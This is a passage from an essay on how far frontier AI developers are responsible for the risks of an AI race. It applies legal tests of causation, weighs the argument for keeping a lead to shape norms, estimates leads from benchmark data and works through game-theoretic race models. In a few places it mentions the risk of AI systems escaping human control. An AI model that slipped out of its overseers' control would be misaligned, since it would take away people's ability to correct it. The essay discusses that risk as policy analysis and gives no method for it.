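Courts usually start with the *but-for test*, under which an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. By that test, a developer seems to have caused very little if a rival would have built the same thing a few months later. Developers have long had this defense. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

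An example shows how far this defence holds. The leader finishes a dangerous system on 1 January, and the follower finishes an equally dangerous one on 1 April, whatever the leader does. Protective measures are ready at the end of that December. Until then, the chance of catastrophe is 2% in each month that one or both systems exist.

| Who builds the system | Months of danger | Chance of catastrophe |
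|---|---|---|
| Both | 12 | 21.5% |
| Only the leader | 12 | 21.5% |
| Only the follower | 9 | 16.6% |
| Neither | 0 | 0% |

Without the leader, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.9 percentage points lower, but without the follower it would not change. Under the but-for test, then, the leader is responsible for 4.9 points, the follower for none, and nobody for the other 16.6. That can't be right, since the two of them together created the whole danger.

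Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, illustrate a fault in the but-for test with three walkers who find a jogger trapped under a tree trunk. Two people could lift the trunk, but all three do. The jogger would still have been freed if any one of them had not helped, so on the but-for test none of them caused his rescue.

They use a different test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright named NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An act is a cause if some set of actual events that includes it was enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without it. The first two walkers together were enough to lift the trunk, and neither could have lifted it alone. The same is true of the other two pairs, so all three walkers are causes of the rescue.

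If we consider only what actually happened, much of the developers' defence fails. From January to March only the leader's system exists, so the leader alone causes the danger, and the follower's plans for April are irrelevant. From April, either system would be enough to create the danger, so both companies cause it.

Braham and van Hees also measure how much each party contributed, by counting the sufficient sets in which its act is necessary. When three firms each dump enough poison in a river to kill all the fish, each gets a third. If we extend the method month by month to the two developers, the leader gets three months to itself and half of the other nine. That is 7.5 of the 12 months, or 62.5% of the exposure, and the follower gets 37.5%. (These are shares of the exposure to danger. If the leader's system went on to cause a catastrophe in June, the follower would not be a cause of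 that catastrophe merely because it had a similar system.)

The but-for test is still useful to a leader deciding whether to pause, because it measures the difference the pause would make, which is 4.9 points in the example. Braham and van Hees are clear that their measure concerns what people have already done, not what they could do. The leader can therefore bear a large share of the blame even if stopping alone would do little good. Confusing the share of blame with the effect of stopping leads people to conclude that a replaceable developer has done nothing wrong, or that a developer with a large share of the blame must be able to end the danger by itself.

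Causal shares don't measure guilt either. Braham and van Hees describe a junior officer who orders the wrongful execution of a prisoner while a senior officer who could overrule him stays silent. Their measure gives the two officers equal shares, but the senior officer is clearly more responsible because he had the authority to stop the execution. No AI company has that authority over another, but a government that could stop the race and stays silent is in the senior officer's position.

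They also discuss a voter who supports a harmful proposal that passes comfortably without his vote. His vote didn't cause the harm, but only by luck, and he may still be to blame. A follower that raced recklessly and never caught up could be in the same position.

Some philosophers doubt that causation comes in degrees. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) examine this question in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, using their own article as the example. If the doubters are right, the 62.5% figure is meaningless, but both developers are still causes from April onwards, so the case against "someone else would have done it" doesn't depend on the percentages.

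### Who makes whom hurry

The same method gives the pace claim a precise meaning. In a race between a leader and two followers, if any two would race without the third, they are like the walkers, and each contributes a third. But if the followers would relax once the leader withdrew, the race requires the leader and at least one follower. Three sets are then sufficient: the leader with the first follower, the leader with the second, and all three together. The leader is necessary in all three sets, while each follower is necessary only in the set that pairs it with the leader, so the leader's share is three fifths and each follower's is one fifth.

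A stricter count, which ignores sets with a spare member, would give the leader a half and each of the two followers a quarter. Braham and van Hees reject that count because it can give badly wrong results. In their example, a committee approves a proposal if its first member votes for it or if at least three of the other four do. When all five vote in favour, the stricter count gives the first member 1/13 and each of the others 3/13, although the first could have carried the proposal alone. Their preferred count gives the first member 11/23 and each of the others 3/23. On either count, the leader in the race has the largest share, provided the followers would relax without it.

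Whether they would is hard to find out, but companies have left some evidence of what made them speed up.

Three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, *The New York Times* reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red", and in January 2023 that Google might "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept in releasing AI. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. The next day Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, added a chatbot to its search engine. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance". This is good evidence that one company's release made another hurry and lower its standards.

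ChatGPT's release is weaker evidence that a *leader* drove the race. Google had built strong language models and kept them largely inside the company, so OpenAI may have been ahead only in what it had released. Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* also reported that OpenAI's executives had rushed ChatGPT out because they feared that a rival would release a chatbot first. One potential rival, Anthropic, had trained an early version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen not to release it. Anthropic's restraint did not prevent the rush, and it released Claude in March 2023.

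In January 2025 a company that was apparently well behind made the leaders talk about going faster. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering, about four months after OpenAI had previewed the first prominent model of that kind. Amodei estimated that V3, the earlier DeepSeek model on which R1 was built, performed close to American models seven to ten months older. But R1 was cheap, and anyone could download it. Altman wrote that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini four days later, but Altman had already promised it for about then, so it isn't clear how much DeepSeek affected OpenAI's schedule.

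The roles reversed that November, when Google released Gemini 3 to strong reviews. Altman declared his own "code red" and put off work on advertising and other products to improve ChatGPT, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within weeks. But a company can also decide not to respond to a rival, as Anthropic did in autumn 2026 when it paused general releases despite Google's series of Gemini 4 releases.

Together, these episodes suggest that the company that most recently surprised the others sets the pace, whatever its rank. Fernández Domingos and Han's finding that players took more risks when they were behind also gives the claim about pace a little support, though the finding is shaky.

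We also don't know how much the race has sped up the development of dangerous systems. If OpenAI had delayed ChatGPT by three months, its researchers would have kept working, and GPT-4, which had finished training in August 2022, would have impressed investors anyway. But earlier investment lets companies buy chips and hire people sooner, and those gains can compound. ChatGPT also made politicians pay attention earlier, which may have sped up some safety work too.

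### Does pressure from behind excuse the leader?

A leader can reply that followers cause the hurry, because a company with nobody close behind could take its time. OpenAI's fear that a rival would release a chatbot first and its response to DeepSeek both support this. In the worked example of the pace claim, there is no race without at least one follower, so followers are among the causes.

That doesn't clear the leader, however. Suppose a driver speeds through a village because the car behind is following too closely, and someone gets hurt. The driver behind behaved badly and shares the blame. The pressure made speeding harder to avoid and can reduce the front driver's blame, especially if slowing down would have been ruinous, but the front driver still chose to speed.

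The same reply is also available to every developer. If the leader is excused because a follower is close behind, then the follower is excused because the leader is moving ahead, and nobody is responsible for a race that all of them are running. It makes more sense to hold each developer responsible for its own speed and for the pressure it knowingly put on others. By that standard the leader often owes more, because it pushes the frontier further into danger, but a follower that repeatedly surprises its rivals may owe as much, because it makes them hurry.

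### From causing danger to proposing restraint

A developer that causes part of the danger from AI has a duty to reduce or repair that part, and it can do much of this without talking to its rivals. Similarly, a factory that poisons a river should stop, clean the water and compensate the people downstream, but it has no obvious duty to organize a meeting with other factories.

Caney distinguishes a duty of *mitigation*, to cut back on what causes climate change, from a duty of *adaptation*, to protect people from the change that will happen anyway. For a developer, mitigation would mean delaying its next system or locking down the one it has. Adaptation would include paying to repair software that its models can break into, or giving other companies tools to detect misuse. The danger claim supports both duties fairly directly. The leverage argument does almost the reverse, since it supports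 a proposal most strongly and a unilateral stop least.

The pace claim is the main link between a company's past acts and a duty to propose restraint. If a company's release led a rival to hire a thousand engineers and relax its safety tests, withdrawing the system or going quiet afterwards won't reverse that. The rival has to slow down as well, and one way to bring that about is to offer it terms, which makes a proposal part of the repair. If another kind of act would work better, such as supporting a law, the company could meet its duty that way instead.

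Who caused the problem also affects what proposal is fair. In 1992 developing countries had a good reason to refuse to cut emissions before rich countries did, and followers could give the same reason for refusing to slow down before a leader that had driven them into a race. Such a leader should offer to slow down first, or at least not ask its followers to go first.

The duty doesn't automatically fall on whichever company is ahead. A company that took the lead last month through quiet, careful research may have done little to make others hurry. It would still have to control the danger of its own new system, but if the company it overtook had spent years provoking the others to race, that company would have the stronger duty to propose restraint.

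## The argument for keeping the lead to shape norms

A leader with leverage over its rivals doesn't have to use it by slowing down. Some people in the industry think it would do more good by staying in front and pulling the others towards safer habits, and that it would waste this power if it let a less careful rival pass. At its strongest, the argument runs:

1. Whoever is in front has the most influence over technical standards, laws and rivals' habits.
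2. A developer loses that influence when it loses the lead.
3. The present leader would use the influence better than the developer most likely to replace it.
4. The good this does exceeds the danger that the leader adds by staying ahead.
5. So the leader should keep its lead.

Someone who accepts this argument can still agree that leverage, a safety buffer and causal responsibility each give the leader a pro tanto duty to propose restraint first, but think that the good it can do by keeping its lead outweighs those duties.

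Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), an early case for staying near the front, argues that safety researchers need to study large models and that too much caution could leave the most safety-conscious of them working on systems "far behind the frontier". This gives a developer a reason to stay close to the leader, but no reason to take the lead itself.

By November 2026 Amodei was arguing that his "Race to the Top" strategy "works better if you are the leading company", because such a company can "pull others upward with more force". He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Rivals can copy the safety methods a company publishes, and they compete with it for staff. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this,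 those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

### Influence from second place

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most capable model on the market. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three policies had the same basic design. They listed dangerous capabilities, planned tests for them, and tied stronger safeguards to the results.

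Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish one. Anthropic, which was not clearly ahead of OpenAI at the time, had supported the bill.

Anthropic, a follower, published first, and OpenAI, the leader, did something similar three months later. That seems to refute the second premise, but Anthropic may not deserve all the credit. METR, then part of another nonprofit, had helped develop the idea. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its own summit in November 2023, and OpenAI was already working on one. Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's safety teams, recalls in *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024) that he and several colleagues objected to an early draft of the Preparedness Framework because it didn't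 say whether OpenAI would release a model it knew was in the highest risk category. OpenAI then promised not to release models in the top two categories unless it could first reduce the risk. Part of the framework therefore came from OpenAI's own staff.

Anthropic was also never far behind. By the time Google DeepMind published its framework, Anthropic had released Claude 3 Opus, which beat GPT-4 on many tests. This history is some evidence that a company close to the front can help start a norm, but little evidence about what a company two years behind could do.

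Leading doesn't guarantee influence either. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, then one of the strongest text generators, partly to encourage other developers to think about misuse before releasing models. Two graduate students published their own replica that August, and OpenAI released the full model in November.

A supporter could reply that safety frameworks spread easily because a company gives up little by publishing one, while getting rivals to delay a profitable model may take pressure that only a leader can apply. The record partly supports this, since Anthropic's demanding promise to contain its own risks whatever other developers did lasted only until February 2026. But by then the company had been near the front for years. If a company cannot keep a demanding norm while it leads, we have little reason to expect it to impose that norm on others.

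Amodei doesn't hold the second premise in its strict form. He says in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz responded to this concession by arguing that Anthropic's strategy makes rivals race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that those practices are still far from good enough. If Anthropic could encourage better practices from second or joint first place, the extra speed would achieve rather little.

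The premise that a developer must stay ahead to keep its norms in place is weakest for laws. A rival may drop a good habit once the leader no longer pressures it to keep up, but SB 53 would bind developers in California even if Anthropic fell to fifth place. A leader that wants to shape the law needs its influence until the law passes, and could give up its lead afterwards.

### Who would use it better

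The third premise requires a company to judge itself against its rivals, which people do badly. Linda Babcock and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of participants the same evidence from a lawsuit over a road accident and asked them to negotiate a settlement, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant. When participants learned their roles before reading the evidence, 28% of the pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned their roles afterwards. Knowing their roles seems to have changed how they read the evidence.

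Executives at the leading company interpret every fact about the race knowing that they are ahead and have a lot of money at stake. Karpf pointed out that when Amodei published his September essay, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Amodei can be sincere and still overrate his own company. Saunders thinks the problem extends to people who have worked hard to make a system safe, because they find it difficult to think critically about how it could go wrong. He wants people without a conflict of interest to take part in such decisions.

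A leading developer may claim that it would use the lead better than its rivals, but they can claim the same. OpenAI's founders didn't want to leave the technology to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build it more carefully. If every developer tries to stay ahead because it trusts itself to use the lead better than its successor would, nobody slows down. At most one of them can be right about being the best, and one may be, since some companies are more careful than others. But a company's own confidence is hardly evidence that it is the one, because a careless company would express it too.

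Outside comparisons are better evidence. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published grades from independent reviewers for the safety practices of several developers. They gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and both xAI and Meta a D. The grades are more than a year old, and reviewers could judge only what they could find out, but they suggest that the strength of the premise depends on who is in second place. If Anthropic lost its lead to OpenAI, a developer graded C would replace one graded C+. Supporters of the argument should consider the nearest rival, though they tend to imagine the most reckless one taking over.

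### The lead over China

The premise looks stronger when the rival is an authoritarian state. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei predicted that AI would probably become the main source of military and economic power. He thought a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind could be like "World War II Marines facing an army of medieval swordsmen". He also feared that AI could make repression permanent.

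He therefore wanted democracies to form a coalition with common safety standards. Members would share chips and the machines that make them, and would deny both to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met the standards. This applies the norm-shaping argument to countries, because others would accept the rules to get access to the leaders' technology.

In September Amodei gave two more reasons, which Bauschard (2026) quotes and criticises in *The Race to What?*. He expected Chinese projects to "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". He thought that even if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He concluded that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

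The first of these reasons fits poorly with the rest of his essay, since the swarm of agents that alarmed him came from an American company. Bauschard finds a similar inconsistency. When Amodei writes about safety, he worries that AI systems will escape human control, but when he writes about China, he assumes they will obey the state that built them. Bauschard agrees the United States shouldn't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei hasn't shown how a lead in models would turn into military domination, which also requires factories, energy, minerals and trained engineers.

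Amodei also urged democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible", as NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported. A country that gives up some of its lead to be cautious can't also keep it as large as possible. Amodei's solution is to hold China back with chip controls, so that the leader has more room to slow down. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues similarly want the United States to extend its lead so that it has more time to manage risks and a stronger position in international negotiations.

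None of this gives Anthropic much reason to stay ahead of OpenAI. If Anthropic paused and OpenAI carried on, the American lead over China would shrink by at most the gap between the two companies. The danger Amodei describes arises if all the leading American companies slow down together, and even then the lead may shrink less than it seems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers would slow down somewhat too, because they learn so much from American ones. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks America's real advantage is having roughly nine times as much AI computing power, which it would still have after a slowdown.

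### Where the argument breaks even

To test the fourth premise, we can compare a future in which the leader stays ahead with one in which it falls to second place. Let *F* be the chance that rivals and governments adopt better norms if it stays in front, and *S* the chance that they adopt them if it is second. Let *G* be the number of percentage points by which those norms would lower the chance of catastrophe, and *D* the number of points that staying ahead adds, by pushing the frontier forward and making rivals hurry. Keeping the lead makes the world safer if

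(*F* − *S*) × *G* > *D*

Suppose *F* is 60%, *G* is 10 points and *D* is 3 points. The numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on *S*:

| Chance of better norms from second place (*S*) | Danger removed by keeping the lead | Danger added | Net effect on the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 points | 3 points | 3 points lower |
| 20% | 4 points | 3 points | 1 point lower |
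| 30% | 3 points | 3 points | No change |
| 40% | 2 points | 3 points | 1 point higher |

Under the strict second premise, *S*, the chance of success from behind, is zero and the argument succeeds easily. The argument breaks even when *S* is 30%, half of *F*, the chance of success from the front. Safety frameworks spread while Anthropic was behind, so *S* could well be that high for norms that are easy to adopt. For more burdensome norms, *S* is probably lower, but so is *F*.

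*G* depends on the third premise. If the likely successor would support nearly the same norms, the difference might be worth only 4 points instead of 10. Keeping the lead would then remove at most 2.4 points of danger, which is less than the 3 it adds, even with *S* at zero.

The danger also grows for as long as the leader stays ahead. If the 3 points represent one point a year for three years, a leader that needed five years to change the norms would add 5 points, and would break even only if *S* were 10%. The argument is therefore stronger for a developer that could soon secure a particular law or standard than for one that only hopes to be a good influence.

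Saunders thinks nobody should impose a significant risk on others just because the benefits are 1.1 times the harms, and suggests that ten times might be enough. In the most favourable row of the table, the benefit is only twice the harm. His margin would rule out a great deal, and one could fairly hold a pause to the same standard, since a pause can also put other people at risk. But some margin makes sense when the company doing the calculation also profits from the answer.

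### The critics of racing

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), argue against the idea that a country serves its own interests by hurrying to build AGI, meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. They think *D* in the inequality is larger than supporters of racing believe, because a race makes nuclear conflict more likely and leaves safety researchers too little time. They think the benefit is smaller, since the winner may not be able to dominate the losers. They also think supporters compare racing with the wrong alternative, because a country that doesn't race can try to negotiate with its rivals or deter them, and might get most of the same benefits with far less danger.

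Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the more a lead is worth, the more dangerous it is to pursue. If superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, that is the best reason to race, but it also gives rivals an excellent reason to sabotage or attack the leader before it finishes. Katzke and Futerman also see a risk of losing control of the system, and of giving whoever controls it so much power that democracy doesn't survive at home. They conclude that the superpowers face a "trust dilemma", which is an assurance game, rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

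Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the balance of power in AI is hard to measure. Nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, so two countries could each go to war expecting to win. They also judge that China doesn't yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint might start such a race.

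These critics write mainly about states, and a company with a three-month lead over another American company won't provoke a war. But their worry about losing control of AI also applies to companies, as does their point about rising stakes. If being first would let one company write the rules for everyone, its rivals have a strong reason to hurry.

Under Saunders's definition, a developer is racing whenever it thinks its own victory would be better than a rival's and, for that reason, does something that would otherwise be bad for the world. By that definition, a company that stays ahead to shape norms is racing even if it sometimes slows down. Amodei could answer that he doesn't want a race at full speed, but that wouldn't show that the company isn't racing.

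The critics' argument is weaker when they present cooperation as a realistic alternative. Trump rejected Amodei's proposal within days, and the hotline he later agreed with China doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. But negotiation can still be worth trying even if it is unlikely to succeed. Saunders observes that the downsides of an attempt are small compared with those of racing, and that there will be no agreement if nobody tries.

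### A lead that nobody spends

A leader can accept that it should use its lead for caution and still never do so. Next year's system will be more dangerous than this year's, so a month of caution will be worth more then. The leader can reason the same way every year.

Suppose that a month of caution is worth 1 unit now and becomes 50% more valuable each year, but that the leader has a 25% chance each year of losing its lead, which would make the month worthless. A month saved for next year is then worth 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.13 units on average, so waiting is better than using it now. The same calculation favors waiting every year, and a leader that always follows it never uses the month and gains nothing. If the leader instead uses the month after five years, it is worth about 1.8 units on average, although there is a 76% chance that the lead will be gone by then.

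A leading developer can have good reasons to delay proposing restraint, but only if it eventually proposes it. Amodei had such a reason. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that time to solve today's safety problems would have been like studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". In September 2026 he said the time for a slowdown had come, and estimated that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well.

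Anthropic's six-week delay is about 12% of the shorter of those periods. Amodei wants to gain the rest through coordination, so the short delay doesn't break a promise, but it leaves most of the lead unused during what he calls the "most treacherous stretch of the journey". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scathing about the company's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would come between the take-off of self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days total 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, the length Amodei wants the law to require, would total 12 to 18 months, close to what Amodei says the world needs.

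A leader has to say in advance what would make it stop deferring restraint, to show that it won't defer forever. Saunders advises anyone in a race to write down an exit strategy, including what they will do if their lead grows large enough that they no longer need to hurry, or if a rival becomes less dangerous. Babcock's experiment suggests writing it early, ideally before the company knows whether it will be ahead when the condition is met.

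In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project was safety-conscious, shared OpenAI's values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values, and Saunders thought the clause mostly unrealistic.

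A trigger is of little use unless outsiders can tell when the developer has reached it. Amodei's proposed checkpoints would partly address this. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, a developer whose model reached a set level of capability would need specific evidence of safety before going further. But Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* noted that he gave no values for the thresholds and presented Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic's scaling policy also gives no value for a "significant lead".

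A firmer version might read: "If our embedded evaluators find that a model can do a month of research without human help, and outside estimates put us at least three months ahead, we will stop training for two months." The company could still break this promise, but everyone would know. A careless rival might plan to overtake it during the pause, so the company would need to keep part of its lead in reserve.

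### Proposals leave the lead where it is

The norm-shaping argument is mainly an objection to unilateral restraint, because a leader that slows down alone gives up its lead. If it only proposes restraint, it keeps its lead while trying to shape norms, which was its reason for wanting the lead. A company undermines its own argument if it says it must stay ahead to influence the industry but never offers the industry any terms.

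A conditional commitment need not reduce the lead either, because the leader can propose terms that preserve it, such as a halt by all developers. Amodei said in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

The July employee letter made a proposal that left everyone's position intact. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and neither had to slow down.

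Proposing restraint could weaken the leading company. Investors may expect slower growth, ambitious researchers may leave for a company that isn't talking about limits, and a government that wants to win the race may favour a competitor. If the company loses enough money and staff, it will also lose its lead.

The evidence from 2026 gives the first two worries little support. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced an actual delay, though one day's trading doesn't prove much. Mowshowitz reproduces a count from the evening of 28 July in which the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The count took company sizes from LinkedIn, and it doesn't show what the other employees thought. But the signatories included many senior researchers, whom a company would least like to lose. Amodei's own account of the Race to the Top implies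 that responsible practices attract staff.

The government is a more serious concern. Trump attacked Amodei's call to slow down, and his administration decides who may buy advanced chips and which companies win federal contracts. Competition law is another risk. Rivals that agree to limit their output can look like a cartel, so Amodei has asked for limited exemptions. Yet Anthropic joined other companies in signing the White House accord about two weeks after Trump's attack, so the proposal had not shut it out. A leader worried about the legal risk can also propose its terms to the government, as the July signatories did, and let officials bring the rivals together.

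## When the lead is narrow

In the worked examples so far, the leader had three or six months to spend on caution. Public test results suggest that by September 2026 the real lead was closer to seven weeks, and the results are uncertain enough that there may have been no lead at all.

### How far ahead the leader is

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the top score for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took first place, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

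The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had changed hands 17 times, but Epoch's count tracks models rather than companies. It includes OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro overtaking OpenAI's own GPT-5.3 Codex in March 2026. Globaia, whose chart of Epoch's data extends to a later record score of 174, counts 12 changes between companies since GPT-4.

How long a model stays first also differs from how far ahead it is. If a company improved its best model every month, each model would be first for only a month, even with the nearest rival two years behind. Epoch's scores allow a more direct estimate of the lead, which is the number of weeks until another company released a model that scored at least as high:

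| Model | Released | First rival to match it | Weeks taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 50 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 14 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 7 |

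GPT-5 ranked first for only 61 days before OpenAI's own GPT-5 Pro overtook it, but no other company matched GPT-5 for 103 days. Judging OpenAI's lead by the shorter figure would underestimate it by six weeks.

In September 2026 the top two models on the index scored about 167 and 165. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress. The median stay at the top is also about seven weeks, but this is a coincidence.

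Two points is also less than the likely error in the scores. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress. Some errors affect both models alike, so we may know the gap between them better than we know either score. But small gaps have reversed before. In Epoch's early summer figures, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0, and in a later edition Fable 5 led by 162.5 to 161.7, though neither model had changed. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method behind the index as "just an early attempt".

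One release can also change the order of the leading companies. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a separate index. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that the gain took OpenAI's model past Google's Gemini 4 Carbon into second place, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

### The companies further back

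The gap between the leading pair and other developers was wider. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It scored 157.3 on Epoch AI's index, more than any earlier Chinese model. OpenAI had passed that level with GPT-5.4 Pro in March, 19 weeks earlier. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that the best open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

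Kimi K3 also scored higher than anything Google, Meta or xAI had released by then, so its Chinese developer ranked third that month, behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

If either OpenAI or Anthropic had stopped alone in July, the other would have continued from almost the same place. If both had stopped, Moonshot would have needed roughly four months to catch up. So the two companies could have used most of the safety buffer only by stopping together.

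### How a small gap limits caution

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how cautious a leader can afford to be when everyone knows how close its rivals are. Their model works like this:

1. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1.
2. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and nothing built later matters.
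3. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster.
4. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The *enmity*, *e*, is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins, and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. The follower can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ, which would make its chance of success just under *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower, so it has no reason to undercut the leader if *s* is at most Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if that is smaller.

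With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 90%. Halving the enmity between the two companies would bring it back to 80%, as would doubling the lead.

More competitors usually mean a smaller gap between the two leading teams. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average gap is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. At maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing the teams' capabilities can add to the danger. If neither of two teams knew anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster would be 50%, because no team would know that a rival was close behind.

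These figures describe where self-interested teams end up, so they don't show that a more cautious leader would make matters worse. Suppose the lead is 0.1, the enmity is 1, and the leader refuses to let its safety fall below 0.5. The follower then wins by setting its safety just under 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls from 90% to about 60%. A company that cared more about avoiding disaster than about winning would have a reason to accept that outcome, however small its lead.

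This works because the follower in the model is only as careless as it needs to be to win. A real follower might be careless because it thinks the danger is exaggerated. It would then stay careless whatever the leader did, and the leader's sacrifice would achieve nothing. So a leader needs to know why its rival takes risks as well as how many it takes.

### Three sizes of lead

The earlier model, in which a leader pauses while its follower sprints, comes from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, where Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when it would be in a state's own interest to pause the development of superintelligence. Two states each choose once, at the same time, whether to pause or race. A state that pauses takes full precautions, and its system is safe if it wins. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both, so its safety level *s* is 0.85.

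Four other quantities matter:

- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability.
- *σ* is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The larger it is, the less a given advantage decides who wins.
- *W* is how much the winner gains over the loser. At 1 the loser gets nothing, and at 0 it does as well as the winner.
- *C* is how bad a catastrophe would be, compared with a safe victory worth 1.

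Let *L* be a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. For the leader this is 1 / (1 + *e*^(Δ/*σ*)), and for the follower it is 1 minus that. Here *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. Racing against a paused rival gives a boost *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*. A state will then pause beside a rival that also pauses if

*C* ≥ *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − *e*^(−*B*)) × *L* − 1

and beside a rival that races if

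*C* ≥ *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (*e*^*B* − 1) × *L* − 1

Depending on where *C* falls, the states are in one of four situations, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. In *Safe Harmony* both pause. *Trust* is the assurance game, in which each will pause if it expects the other to. In *Preemption* both race. In *Subversion* the leader pauses and the follower races.

With *σ* = 0.1 and *W* = 1, the settings for one of the paper's charts, the two thresholds become 5.18*L* − 1 and 19.7*L* − 1. If the states are level, *L* is one half for both. Each will then pause if its rival does once *C* reaches about 1.6, but will pause alone only once *C* reaches about 8.9. When *C* is between those values, the states are in the assurance game.

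With an advantage of 0.2, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice. It will pause alone once *C* reaches about 1.4. The follower will keep racing until *C* is about 3.6, even if the leader has paused, because sprinting is its only good chance of winning.

Suppose both think a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe victory would be good, so *C* is 2. What they do then depends on the lead:

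| Lead | Result when *C* = 2 | Leader's chance of winning if both race | Its chance if it pauses alone | Chance of catastrophe if it pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Each pauses if it trusts the other to | 50% | 18% | 12% |
| 0.1 | Both race | 73% | 38% | 9% |
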